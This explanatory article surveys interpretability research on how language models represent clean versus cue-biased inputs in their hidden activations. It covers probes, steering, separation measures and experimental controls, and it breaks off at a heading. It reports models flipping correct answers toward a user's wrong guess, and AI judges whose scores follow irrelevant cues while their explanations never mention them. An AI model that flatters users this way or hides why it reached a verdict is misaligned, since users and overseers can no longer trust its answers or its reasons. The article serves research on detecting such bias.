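# How language models represent biased and clean inputs in their hidden activations

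## Hidden activations, surface cues and paired inputs

A large language model's answers can depend on parts of the input that have no bearing on the right answer. A model that picks the correct option in a multiple-choice test may switch to a wrong one after the user adds "I think the answer is C". A model that grades answers may mark one down after someone attaches a note saying that most reviewers found it unhelpful. In much of the research on these effects, researchers change the input and record how the output changes. Newer work compares the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for the original and altered inputs.

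A hidden activation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a language model computes for one piece of text at one stage of processing. A surface cue is a feature of the input that should not affect the answer, such as its tone, its length, the claimed author or a user's guess. Much of the research is on ordinary chat models, but AI judges and reward models also come up often. An AI judge is a language model that people use to score or compare answers, usually from other models. A reward model scores how good each answer is, and developers train other models to produce answers that score higher.

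### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the equation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for one layer comes to

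h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the attention module adds and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

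The individual entries of these vectors usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space and adjusted the model's weights to match, the model would behave exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect a particular concept to sit in a particular entry. This is one reason researchers look for directions in the space, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

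They also discard most of the 13 million numbers and keep the vectors of the last token before the answer. At each position, the attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) use only the current and preceding positions, while the MLP handles each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. The vector of an early word therefore cannot reflect a hint that comes after it, but the last token's vector can draw on the entire prompt. The model also computes the probabilities for the next token from that last vector, so if the prompt ends just where the model has to write "A", "B", "C" or "D", the model computes its answer from it. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, records the final token's vector at all 80 layers of its model and calls this standard practice. However, this vector reflects what the model computes over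 earlier tokens only if attention has carried it forward.

### One task, two inputs

Suppose a question has four options and the correct one is A. The clean input is the question with its options, and the biased input is the same text plus the sentence "I think the answer is C". Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used thousands of such pairs in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They dropped pairs in which the cue named the correct option or the model answered the clean input incorrectly. A remaining pair counts as flipped if the model switches to the cue's wrong option, as resisted if it stays with the correct answer, and as neither if it switches to a different wrong option.

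Researchers build pairs for AI judges in the same way. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, or appended a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. Four of their seven cue types leave the answer itself unchanged. For the other three, they had a language model add filler phrases, a citation or scholarly vocabulary, so whether the answer is still the same is more a matter of judgement. They had people check the two types that involve rewriting the prose, and the rated quality stayed the same.

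Pairing controls for subject matter. A question about contract law and one about geography produce different activations whether or not either contains a cue, and this difference can easily hide the cue's effect. Subtracting the clean activation from the biased one at the same layer cancels much of what the two inputs share and leaves the displacement. The displacement still reflects more than the cue's meaning, because the extra sentence also lengthens the prompt and shifts later tokens to new positions. A careful experiment therefore includes a neutral-insertion control, a third input in which text of similar length, inserted at the same place, gives no reason to change the answer.

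Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, define a cue as added text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. A user's guess may not fit this definition, because in ordinary life another person's opinion is often some evidence, and a model that gives it a little weight is not obviously making a mistake. The multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because the cue always points to a wrong option and the main comparisons use questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. Switching to the cued option therefore always lowers accuracy, whether or not models should defer to users in general.

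A spurious feature is a related idea, but it is defined over a collection of examples rather than a single input. It is a property that correlates with the answer, or with the reward, without being a reason for it. Agreement with the user is the standard example. Summarising earlier work, Gupta, Zhang and Jin write that human raters can prefer answers that agree with them, reward models can learn this preference, and further training against the reward model can strengthen it. Agreement then correlates with high reward even when the user is wrong. Adding "I think the answer is C" to a question is one way to test whether a model has come to rely on agreement.

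### Directions, probes and steering

Most of this research assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, projecting an activation onto the concept's direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

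In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They object that hardly any result could refute the weak version. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature, and an experiment they recount shows why the definition matters. Researchers had trained a network on records of Othello games and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier. Accuracy was 62–75% when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, but rose to 99% when they classified it as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Similarly, a failure to find a direction for some bias may mean only that the researcher has described the bias in the wrong terms.

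The classifier in that experiment is a probe. To build one for a surface cue, a researcher collects last-token activations at one layer, labels each as coming from a clean or a biased input, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in the fitting, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points under almost any arrangement, even with random labels. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task with random labels, and keeping the probe as simple as possible. Even a good probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with its target. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case in which the verb "walk" occurs only in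 the plural and "go" only in the singular. Identifying the verb then reveals the number, even after the part of the representation that encodes number has been erased. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of only observing them, as probing does. While the model is running, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets its strength, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The vector v is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. For example, if one group contains prompts that the model refuses and the other contains prompts that it answers, adding v can make the model refuse more or less often. If the output changes as predicted, and a random vector of the same length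 does not have this effect, the researcher has evidence that the direction influences behaviour. Barez and colleagues do not call such a result an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several features at once, and a direction found on one dataset may not work on another.

### Where these methods come from

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) used this kind of regularity to study bias in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They found a direction for gender and used it to generate analogies such as "midwife" to "doctor", which raters overwhelmingly marked as biased. They then removed the gender component from the embeddings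 of words that should not have one. Guerner and colleagues trace to this paper the hypothesis that all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace, meaning a few directions.

Unlike a word embedding, which is the same in every sentence, a hidden activation depends on context. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested whether the linear structure found in word embeddings also appears in the hidden activations of ELMo and BERT, two earlier language models. They needed at most ten dimensions to identify a word's part of speech nearly as well as with the full vector, which has 768 or more.

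Researchers soon moved from grammar to more abstract properties. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), concluded from plots, probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), proposed one way this could arise. If true statements tend to appear next to other true statements in the training text, telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy transformer trained on such text did develop a linear representation of truth. Zou and colleagues (2023) grouped methods for reading and changing such directions under the name representation engineering. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, some of them about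 animal or human cognition, and 612 by December 2025.

### Cue presence and cue effect

Truth and part of speech are things a model ought to represent. With surface cues it is less clear what finding a direction should mean, because a model may register a cue and still answer correctly. Cue presence is whether the input contains the cue, whatever the model then answers. Cue effect is whether the cue changes the answer or the score. For the question above, where A is correct and the cue points to C, the possibilities are these:

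| | Model answers A (correct) | Model answers C (the cued option) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | The reference case | An ordinary mistake, which the analysis leaves out |
| **Biased input** | Resisted: the cue is present and does not change the answer | Flipped: the cue is present and changes the answer |

A probe that tells clean from biased inputs measures whether a cue is present, so it could be right every time on a model that resists every cue. In many cases, models resist the cue more often than they follow it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that assistant models changed 4% to 98% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the type of cue. The cue is in the prompt whether the rate is 4% or 98%, and attention can carry it to the last token just as easily.

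The activations are likely to differ because the two inputs contain different words, and a good answer may have to take account of the extra ones. A model that replies "you suggested C, but the correct answer is A" has to represent the user's suggestion in order to reject it. Later layers may also not use the information. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the separation of clean from negatively biased inputs as a sanity check, and note that it succeeds even when the judge's score does not change. To estimate their bias directions, they kept only pairs whose scores had shifted in the expected direction, with a threshold of two points on a ten-point scale.

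A cue can also have a partial effect. It may raise the probability of C from 5% to 30% while the model still answers A. This case falls under "resisted" in the table, even though the cue changed the model's probabilities. Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore report the change in the probability of the cued option alongside the share of flipped answers.

Comparing flipped with resisted answers within the bottom row comes closer to measuring the cue's effect. Every input in that comparison contains the cue, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting it. But it could still succeed by detecting difficulty, because the questions on which a model flips may be harder. In one experiment, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on the clean versions of those questions, which contain no cue, and attributed to the cue only the amount by which the probe did better on the biased versions.

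## How clustering and displacement are measured

Researchers compare clean and biased activations in two main ways. They can subtract each clean activation from its biased partner and summarise the displacements, or treat the activations as two clouds of points and fit a boundary between them. Both methods produce a direction, and Xu and colleagues call both the "bias direction". The two directions can differ considerably even on the same data, because subtraction measures how the activations move, while the boundary is fitted to separate the groups as well as possible.

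### Summarising the shifts

Take n pairs of inputs at one layer. The displacement of pair i is

dᵢ = hᵢ(biased) − hᵢ(clean)

and the mean displacement is

d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = μ(biased) − μ(clean)

where μ stands for the average activation of a group. Researchers usually call d̄ the difference of means. It comes out the same whether or not one knows which inputs form a pair. Dividing it by its length, ‖d̄‖, gives a unit vector, which lets researchers report direction and size separately.

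The mean can hide disagreement among the pairs. If half the inputs move one way and half move exactly the opposite way, d̄ is zero although every activation has moved. Cosine similarity gives a check:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it to compare individual activation differences with their mean on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. These differences were between examples with and without a behaviour, rather than between biased and clean inputs, but the same check works for surface cues.

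A few extreme pairs can also pull the mean a long way, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. The geometric median g minimises the sum of the plain distances instead:

‖d₁ − g‖ + ‖d₂ − g‖ + … + ‖dₙ − g‖

If nine pairs move by 1 along a line and a tenth pair moves by 101, the mean displacement is 11 and the geometric median is 1.

A third summary comes from principal component analysis (PCA). The top principal component is the unit vector v along which the displacements vary most, so it maximises

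Σ (v·(dᵢ − d̄))²

Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the mean displacement d̄, which removes the shift that all pairs share. If every displacement were identical, nothing would remain and the top component would be undefined. The top component resembles the mean when the pairs move in a common direction by different amounts, but otherwise it may point in a very different direction. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to decide which end counts as more biased.

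### Finding a boundary

A linear boundary is the set of points h where w·h + b = 0. The vector w, called the normal, is perpendicular to the boundary.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the gap between the group averages as large as possible relative to the spread within the groups. Let S be the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. LDA then maximises

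(v·d̄)² / (vᵀSv)

and the answer points in the direction of S⁻¹d̄. In other words, LDA starts from the difference of means and discounts the directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

S is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The estimate also has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Researchers therefore use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, usually a multiple of the identity matrix. Stronger shrinkage brings the LDA direction closer to the difference of means.

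Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h comes from a biased input as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). It chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large w. If the biased and clean activations are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the dataset is large, logistic regression without the penalty gives nearly the same direction as LDA.

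A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the widest band around it that is free of points. With labels yᵢ = 1 for biased and −1 for clean inputs, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))

where C sets the cost of points that lie inside the band or on the wrong side. Points well outside the band have no influence on the result, whereas every point influences LDA.

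### Distances and scores

The Euclidean distance between two groups is ‖d̄‖, the straight-line distance between their averages. It depends on the overall size of the activations, which changes from layer to layer, so raw values from two layers are not comparable. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, corrected for this when they gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images under two different instructions. They divided the squared change in the last-token activations by the squared size of the original activations. The ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 near the top.

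The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap relative to the spread of the data:

D = √(d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄)

The formula gives a gap of a given size more weight in directions where activations vary less. Replacing d̄ with h − μ(clean) gives the distance of a single activation h from the clean average. Xu and colleagues used this distance to choose the biased activations for their boundary methods, keeping only those further from the clean average than 90% of the clean activations were. Points chosen for being far away will look separate, so a fair test of such a boundary has to include biased inputs that did not pass this filter.

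The silhouette score measures how tightly points cluster. For each point, one computes its average distance to the other points in its own group ("own") and to the points of the nearest other group ("other"). The score is

(other − own) / max(own, other)

which is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups, near 0 for overlapping ones and negative for a point that lies closer to the other group. The average over all points describes the whole clustering.

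AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, measures separation along a single direction. If the scores of both groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where "gap" is the difference between the average scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. AUROC needs no threshold. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 1 on a new dataset and still get half its answers wrong, if all the scores there are higher than on the dataset that set the threshold. What an AUROC measures also depends on the labels. With "clean" and "biased" as the labels it concerns cue presence, and with "flipped" and "resisted" it comes closer to cue effect.

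### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries. Clean points have an average of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 on the first axis, 0.25 on the second and no covariance. Biased points have the same spread and an average of (1, 1). The Euclidean distance between the averages is √2, or 1.41. The Mahalanobis distance is

√(1²/4 + 1²/0.25) = √4.25 ≈ 2.06

The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). For LDA, dividing each entry of (1, 1) by the variance on its axis gives (0.25, 4), which scales to (0.06, 1.00). The cosine similarity of the two directions is about 0.75. If the groups have normal distributions, the directions separate them as follows:

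| Direction | Unit vector | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| LDA | (0.06, 1.00) | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

The difference of means describes the movement correctly, since the biased points have moved equally far along both axes. It separates the groups poorly because it weights both axes equally, even though the points vary widely along the first. LDA separates them much better by nearly ignoring the first axis. But someone who read the LDA direction as a description of the cue's effect would wrongly conclude that the cue hardly affects that axis. Shrinkage gives a direction between the two. Adding 1 to both variances changes the LDA direction to (0.24, 0.97).

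Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.75 may be estimates of the same underlying shift, made for different purposes. In their AI judges, Xu and colleagues found cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 between directions that summarise shifts and directions that define boundaries, and at least 0.91 between directions of the same type.

The silhouette score for this example is below 0.2, even though LDA reaches an AUROC of 0.93. The score uses Euclidean distances, and the wide spread on the first axis dominates them. A probe can therefore work very well even when the silhouette score is low.

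A shift of a given size is harder to detect from distance alone when there are more dimensions. With 4,096 normally distributed entries, a typical clean point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from the clean average. Shifting a group by 2.06 raises its average squared distance from 4,096 to about 4,100, but the squared distances of clean points have a standard deviation of about 90. An individual point's distance from the clean average would therefore be almost useless for telling whether the cue was present, although projecting the points onto the right direction would still give an AUROC of 0.93.

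### What PCA and MDS plots preserve

Papers often show clustering in a two-dimensional plot. A PCA plot pools all the activations and shows them along the two directions in which they vary most. A direction's variance explained is the share of the total variance that lies along it.

In the worked example, with equal numbers of clean and biased points, the pooled data have variances of 4.25 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25. The first principal component is about (1.00, 0.07). It explains 90% of the variance, but its AUROC is only 0.65. The second component explains the other 10% and has an AUROC of 0.90. PCA does not use the labels, and most of the variance here is unrelated to the cue.

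A two-dimensional PCA plot of two-dimensional data shows both components, so the separation between the groups would still be visible. With 4,096 dimensions, the activations may vary more along dozens of directions that reflect topic or wording than along the direction that reflects the cue, and the plot would then omit the cue direction. Overlap in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the groups overlap in the full space.

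Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from the distances between all pairs of points and places the points on a plane so that the distances on the plane match the originals as closely as possible. A common version minimises

Σ (δᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

where δᵢⱼ is the original distance between points i and j, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their positions in the plot. The axes have no meaning of their own, and one can rotate or mirror the plot freely. Some distortion is usually unavoidable. Three points can all be equally far from one another on a plane but four cannot, and in high-dimensional data many points are at similar distances from one another. Two groups that look close in an MDS plot, or a cluster that looks tight, may therefore be a product of the compression.

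Xu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of plot can matter. Their MDS plot shows the clean activations of an AI judge in a tight cluster, with most of the biased ones far away. When they applied PCA to the raw activations, the groups stayed mixed along components that together explain over 80% of the variance. Classical MDS on Euclidean distances gives the same picture as PCA, so the disagreement must come from the version of MDS, the distance measure or the choice of points. Measuring separation in the full space, on inputs not used to fit the direction, avoids this dependence on the plot.

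### Representing a feature and reading it

The gap between the difference of means and LDA is not just a quirk of noisy data. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe an activation as a sum of features:

h = z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₘrₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and rᵢ is its representation vector, the direction in which the feature moves the activation. A linear probe uses a second vector, pᵢ, and works if pᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

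pᵢ·h = z₁(pᵢ·r₁) + z₂(pᵢ·r₂) + … + zₘ(pᵢ·rₘ)

The probe vector pᵢ therefore needs a dot product close to 1 with rᵢ, the model's representation of the probe's feature, and close to 0 with the representation vectors of the other features. This makes pᵢ nearly perpendicular to those other vectors, but not necessarily parallel to rᵢ.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". If the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", then (1, 0) fails as a probe for "cat" because it also responds to happy texts without cats. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", although it lies at 45 degrees to the representation vector for "cat".

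The angle can be much larger. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular while the representation vectors of different features are almost parallel. They also prove that the two vectors must nearly coincide if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the reading errors are small. When at most k of a model's m features are active at once, they show that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes, and that not much less will do. For nonlinear decoding, k log(m/k) is enough. A model could therefore represent a feature linearly in a space too small for any linear probe to read it accurately. The proofs establish which arrangements are possible but don't show how often language models use the more unusual ones.

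The difference of means estimates how the activation changes with the cue, while the boundary methods estimate how to read the cue from the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls the first approach an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from a property, and the second a decoding probe, which predicts the property from the activation. Neuroscientists already widely use the encoding approach and call it "brain encoding".

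The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simple example of how reading weights can mislead. One measurement equals the target minus some noise, and a second is that noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so the best predictor gives both the same weight, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the target. Similarly, a probe for a surface cue can give a large weight to an entry that only helps cancel out the topic.

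The standard remedy is the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it to interpret its decoders. In the worked example, multiplying the LDA weights (0.25, 4) by the within-group variances (4, 0.25) gives (1, 1), which is again the difference of means.

### When a single shift is not enough

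Adding the same vector to every clean activation amounts to assuming that the cue moves them all in the same way. Mathematicians call such a map a translation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested how much of an instruction's effect a translation captures. They fitted five types of map from the activations under instruction A to those under instruction B, each more flexible than the one before:

- a translation
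- a rotation or reflection with one overall scaling
- the same with a separate scaling for each axis
- an affine map, which can also mix dimensions in any linear way
- a small neural network

They fitted each map on four fifths of the texts or images, tested it on the rest, and computed

R² = 1 − ‖B − f(A)‖² / ‖B − A‖²

which is the share of the change that the map f explains. It is a different quantity from the variance explained by a principal component, though papers often use similar words for both. Translation explained the largest share, especially in early layers, and the affine map added the most to it.

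A translation does not change the distances within a group, so it cannot move images with the same number of people closer together, as happened when the instruction was to count people. It also leaves silhouette scores unchanged. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the clusters.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also inserted the mapped activations into the running models. In one case, they gave the model a picture and the question "What is the capital of France?" and tried to make it count people instead. When the map was a translation, the model answered with a number but did not get it right, saying "two" for image after image. When the map was a rotation and scaling, the model's answers matched those from real counting activations for five of the seven images they list. A surface cue normally leaves the task unchanged, so translation may well explain a different share of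 its effect. Still, the example shows that a map can explain most of the change in the activations and miss the part that determines the answer.

Some features also need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would not count as one two-dimensional feature, because they can vary independently. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that the models use these circles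 to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

A difference of means could completely miss a feature whose values are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, because their average is the circle's centre. The evidence for circular features comes from days and months, not surface cues. One dimension is sometimes enough. Guerner and colleagues found that a single direction held a large share of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural.

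If the displacements for one cue spread over several directions, researchers can describe them with a bias subspace. They take the first few principal components of the displacements and report how much of the variance these explain together. If four components explain 90%, they capture most of the differences between pairs, but the model need not have a single four-dimensional representation of the cue. A note about unhappy reviewers, for example, might activate several separate features, such as disapproval, doubt and the idea of a crowd.

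Two groups can differ without any shift between their means. Suppose that clean and biased points are normally distributed on some axis, both with mean 0 but with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The difference of means is zero and a linear probe does no better than chance, but scoring points by their squared values gives an AUROC of about 0.80. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in image models, where methods that linearly remove a concept from the activations can leave information about it in the covariance that a quadratic classifier can still detect.

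### Controls

A direction that separates clean from biased activations can have several explanations besides the meaning of the cue. Each of these controls addresses a different one:

| Control | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out datasets | Fits the direction on some datasets and tests it on others | The direction reflects the topics or format of the first datasets |
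| Shuffled labels | Swaps "clean" and "biased" at random within pairs and repeats the whole analysis | The method would find a separation in any data |
| Random directions | Repeats the measurement with random vectors of the same length | Any direction would do as well |
| Same probe on clean inputs | Tries to tell flipped from resisted questions before adding the cue | The flipped questions were different or harder to begin with |
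| Neutral insertions | Adds text of similar length at the same place that gives no reason to change the answer | Any added text would move the activations in this way |

Test inputs should come from questions that were not used for fitting, because two inputs about the same question have much in common. Xu and colleagues kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, and left three of their nine datasets out of the fitting. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results show why holding out whole datasets matters. When they fitted maps on emotional stories and applied them to passages in various writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers than it did within a single dataset. The wording of the cue should also differ between fitting and testing. Otherwise a probe may have learned to recognise one sentence, such as "I think the answer is C", rather than users' guesses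 in general.

Shuffling the labels within pairs gives a baseline for both the size of a shift and the performance of a probe. If 100 displacements each have a length of 10 but point in unrelated directions, their mean will still have a length of about 1 by chance. Randomly swapping the labels reverses some of the displacements, and repeating this many times shows how long the mean displacement tends to be by chance. A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on held-out inputs. If it does much better, information has probably leaked between the training and test data.

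Random directions provide a baseline for cosines and steering effects. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to be chance. Even so, at a cosine of 0.2, only 4% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. A uniformly random vector mostly points in directions where activations hardly vary, so a stricter baseline is the difference between two randomly chosen clean activations, scaled to the same length as the vector being tested.

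The last two controls in the table concern different comparisons. Running the probe on clean inputs helps when the groups are flipped and resisted answers, and neutral insertions help when the groups are clean and biased inputs. With neutral insertions, researchers can replace the ordinary displacement with

h(biased) − h(neutral)

where both inputs contain an insertion. The result depends on the choice of neutral text. "I think this question is interesting" keeps the user's voice and leaves out the guess, while a sentence about the weather removes both, so the remaining difference would include any effect of the user speaking at all.

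## Where AI judges place answers with surface cues

An AI judge's stated reasons for a verdict are a poor guide to whether a surface cue affected it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. When the labels were the dates 1950 and 2025, the swap caused a 30-percentage-point change in how often GPT-4o preferred the first answer to a factual question, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Xu and colleagues looked for traces of such cues in AI judges' hidden activations.

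### Fourteen versions of every answer

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine, common sense and social stereotypes. For each of the 4,500 questions, one of six language models wrote an answer. The researchers produced a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven cue types, which gave 63,000 biased inputs. Seven judges, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, scored answers from 1 to 10. Under the default prompt, they had to be very strict, keep scores of 7 or higher for exceptional answers, and reply with only a number.

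One question asks where a man is if he lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees. The clean answer chooses "forest" and explains in three sentences that moss and trees are typical of one. The table shows how the cues changed this answer, along with the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's score over all 4,500 questions. The model's average score for clean answers was 5.84.

| Cue type | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
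|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" in front | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" in front | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | Extra filler phrases | +0.16 | Shortened text | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Note that 96% of previous reviewers rated it as high-quality | −0.46 | Note that 19% did | −1.56 |
| Authority | A citation supplied by a language model | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
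| Sentiment | Scholarly vocabulary | +0.17 | An irritated, gloomy tone | −0.07 |
| Refinement | Note that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that it is raw AI output that nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate provided it | −0.19 | Note that a known extremist provided it | −0.94 |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes most of these types in its list of 12 judge biases. The two versions of a cue are not always opposites. For example, an extremist is not the opposite of an LGBTQ+ advocate, and a shorter answer counts as worse only if the judge favors longer answers.

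The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print have a slot for the answer but none for the question, so the judges seem to have rated each answer without seeing the question. The notes are also inside the markers that enclose the answer, so a judge could reasonably treat a note as part of the text it has to rate.

### Lower scores for bad signs, little reward for good ones

All seven judges gave answers lower scores when the cue was unfavourable. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. In Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, the effects ranged from −0.35 to −0.65. Favourable cues added only 0.02 to 0.24 points. That range excludes the approving review note and the advocate note, both of which lowered Llama's scores. With all seven types included, Llama's average gain is 0.07.

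Favourable cues barely changed scores even when clean answers were well below the top of the scale, so lack of room to rise does not explain their small effect. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with four prompts, strict or lenient and with or without step-by-step reasoning. Clean answers averaged about 8.5 to 8.7 under the lenient prompts and 5.3 to 5.7 under the strict ones, and favourable cues moved the average by less than 0.06 points in every case. The strict prompts roughly halved the loss from unfavourable cues, from about 0.8 points to 0.35, while asking for reasoning first made little difference.

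How much a cue matters also depends on the subject. On Llama, the extremist note lowered scores by between 0.55 and 0.77 points on seven of the benchmarks, but by about 2 points on the two on social reasoning and stereotypes. Missing citations reduced them by 1.25 points on medical questions and 0.41 on school mathematics. The drop from reviewer disapproval ranged from 1.03 points on medical questions to 2.46 on common-sense ones. Xu and colleagues describe this last effect as strongest on reasoning tasks, which fits the common-sense benchmark but not school mathematics, where the drop was 1.21.

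Newer judges show a similar asymmetry. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, that could run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it had succeeded or failed. On four of the five datasets, notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes of success. The exception was a set of software bugs, where the agent's work often included passing tests. Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests make a judge harder to persuade that the work failed.

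Popular opinion alone may have lost some of its influence. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. They counted a judge as biased if it was clear that the cue changed at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, and none of their five language-model judges from 2026 met that criterion. But they did not test disapproval of a single answer, which had the largest effect in Xu and colleagues' data.

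### The baseline cloud

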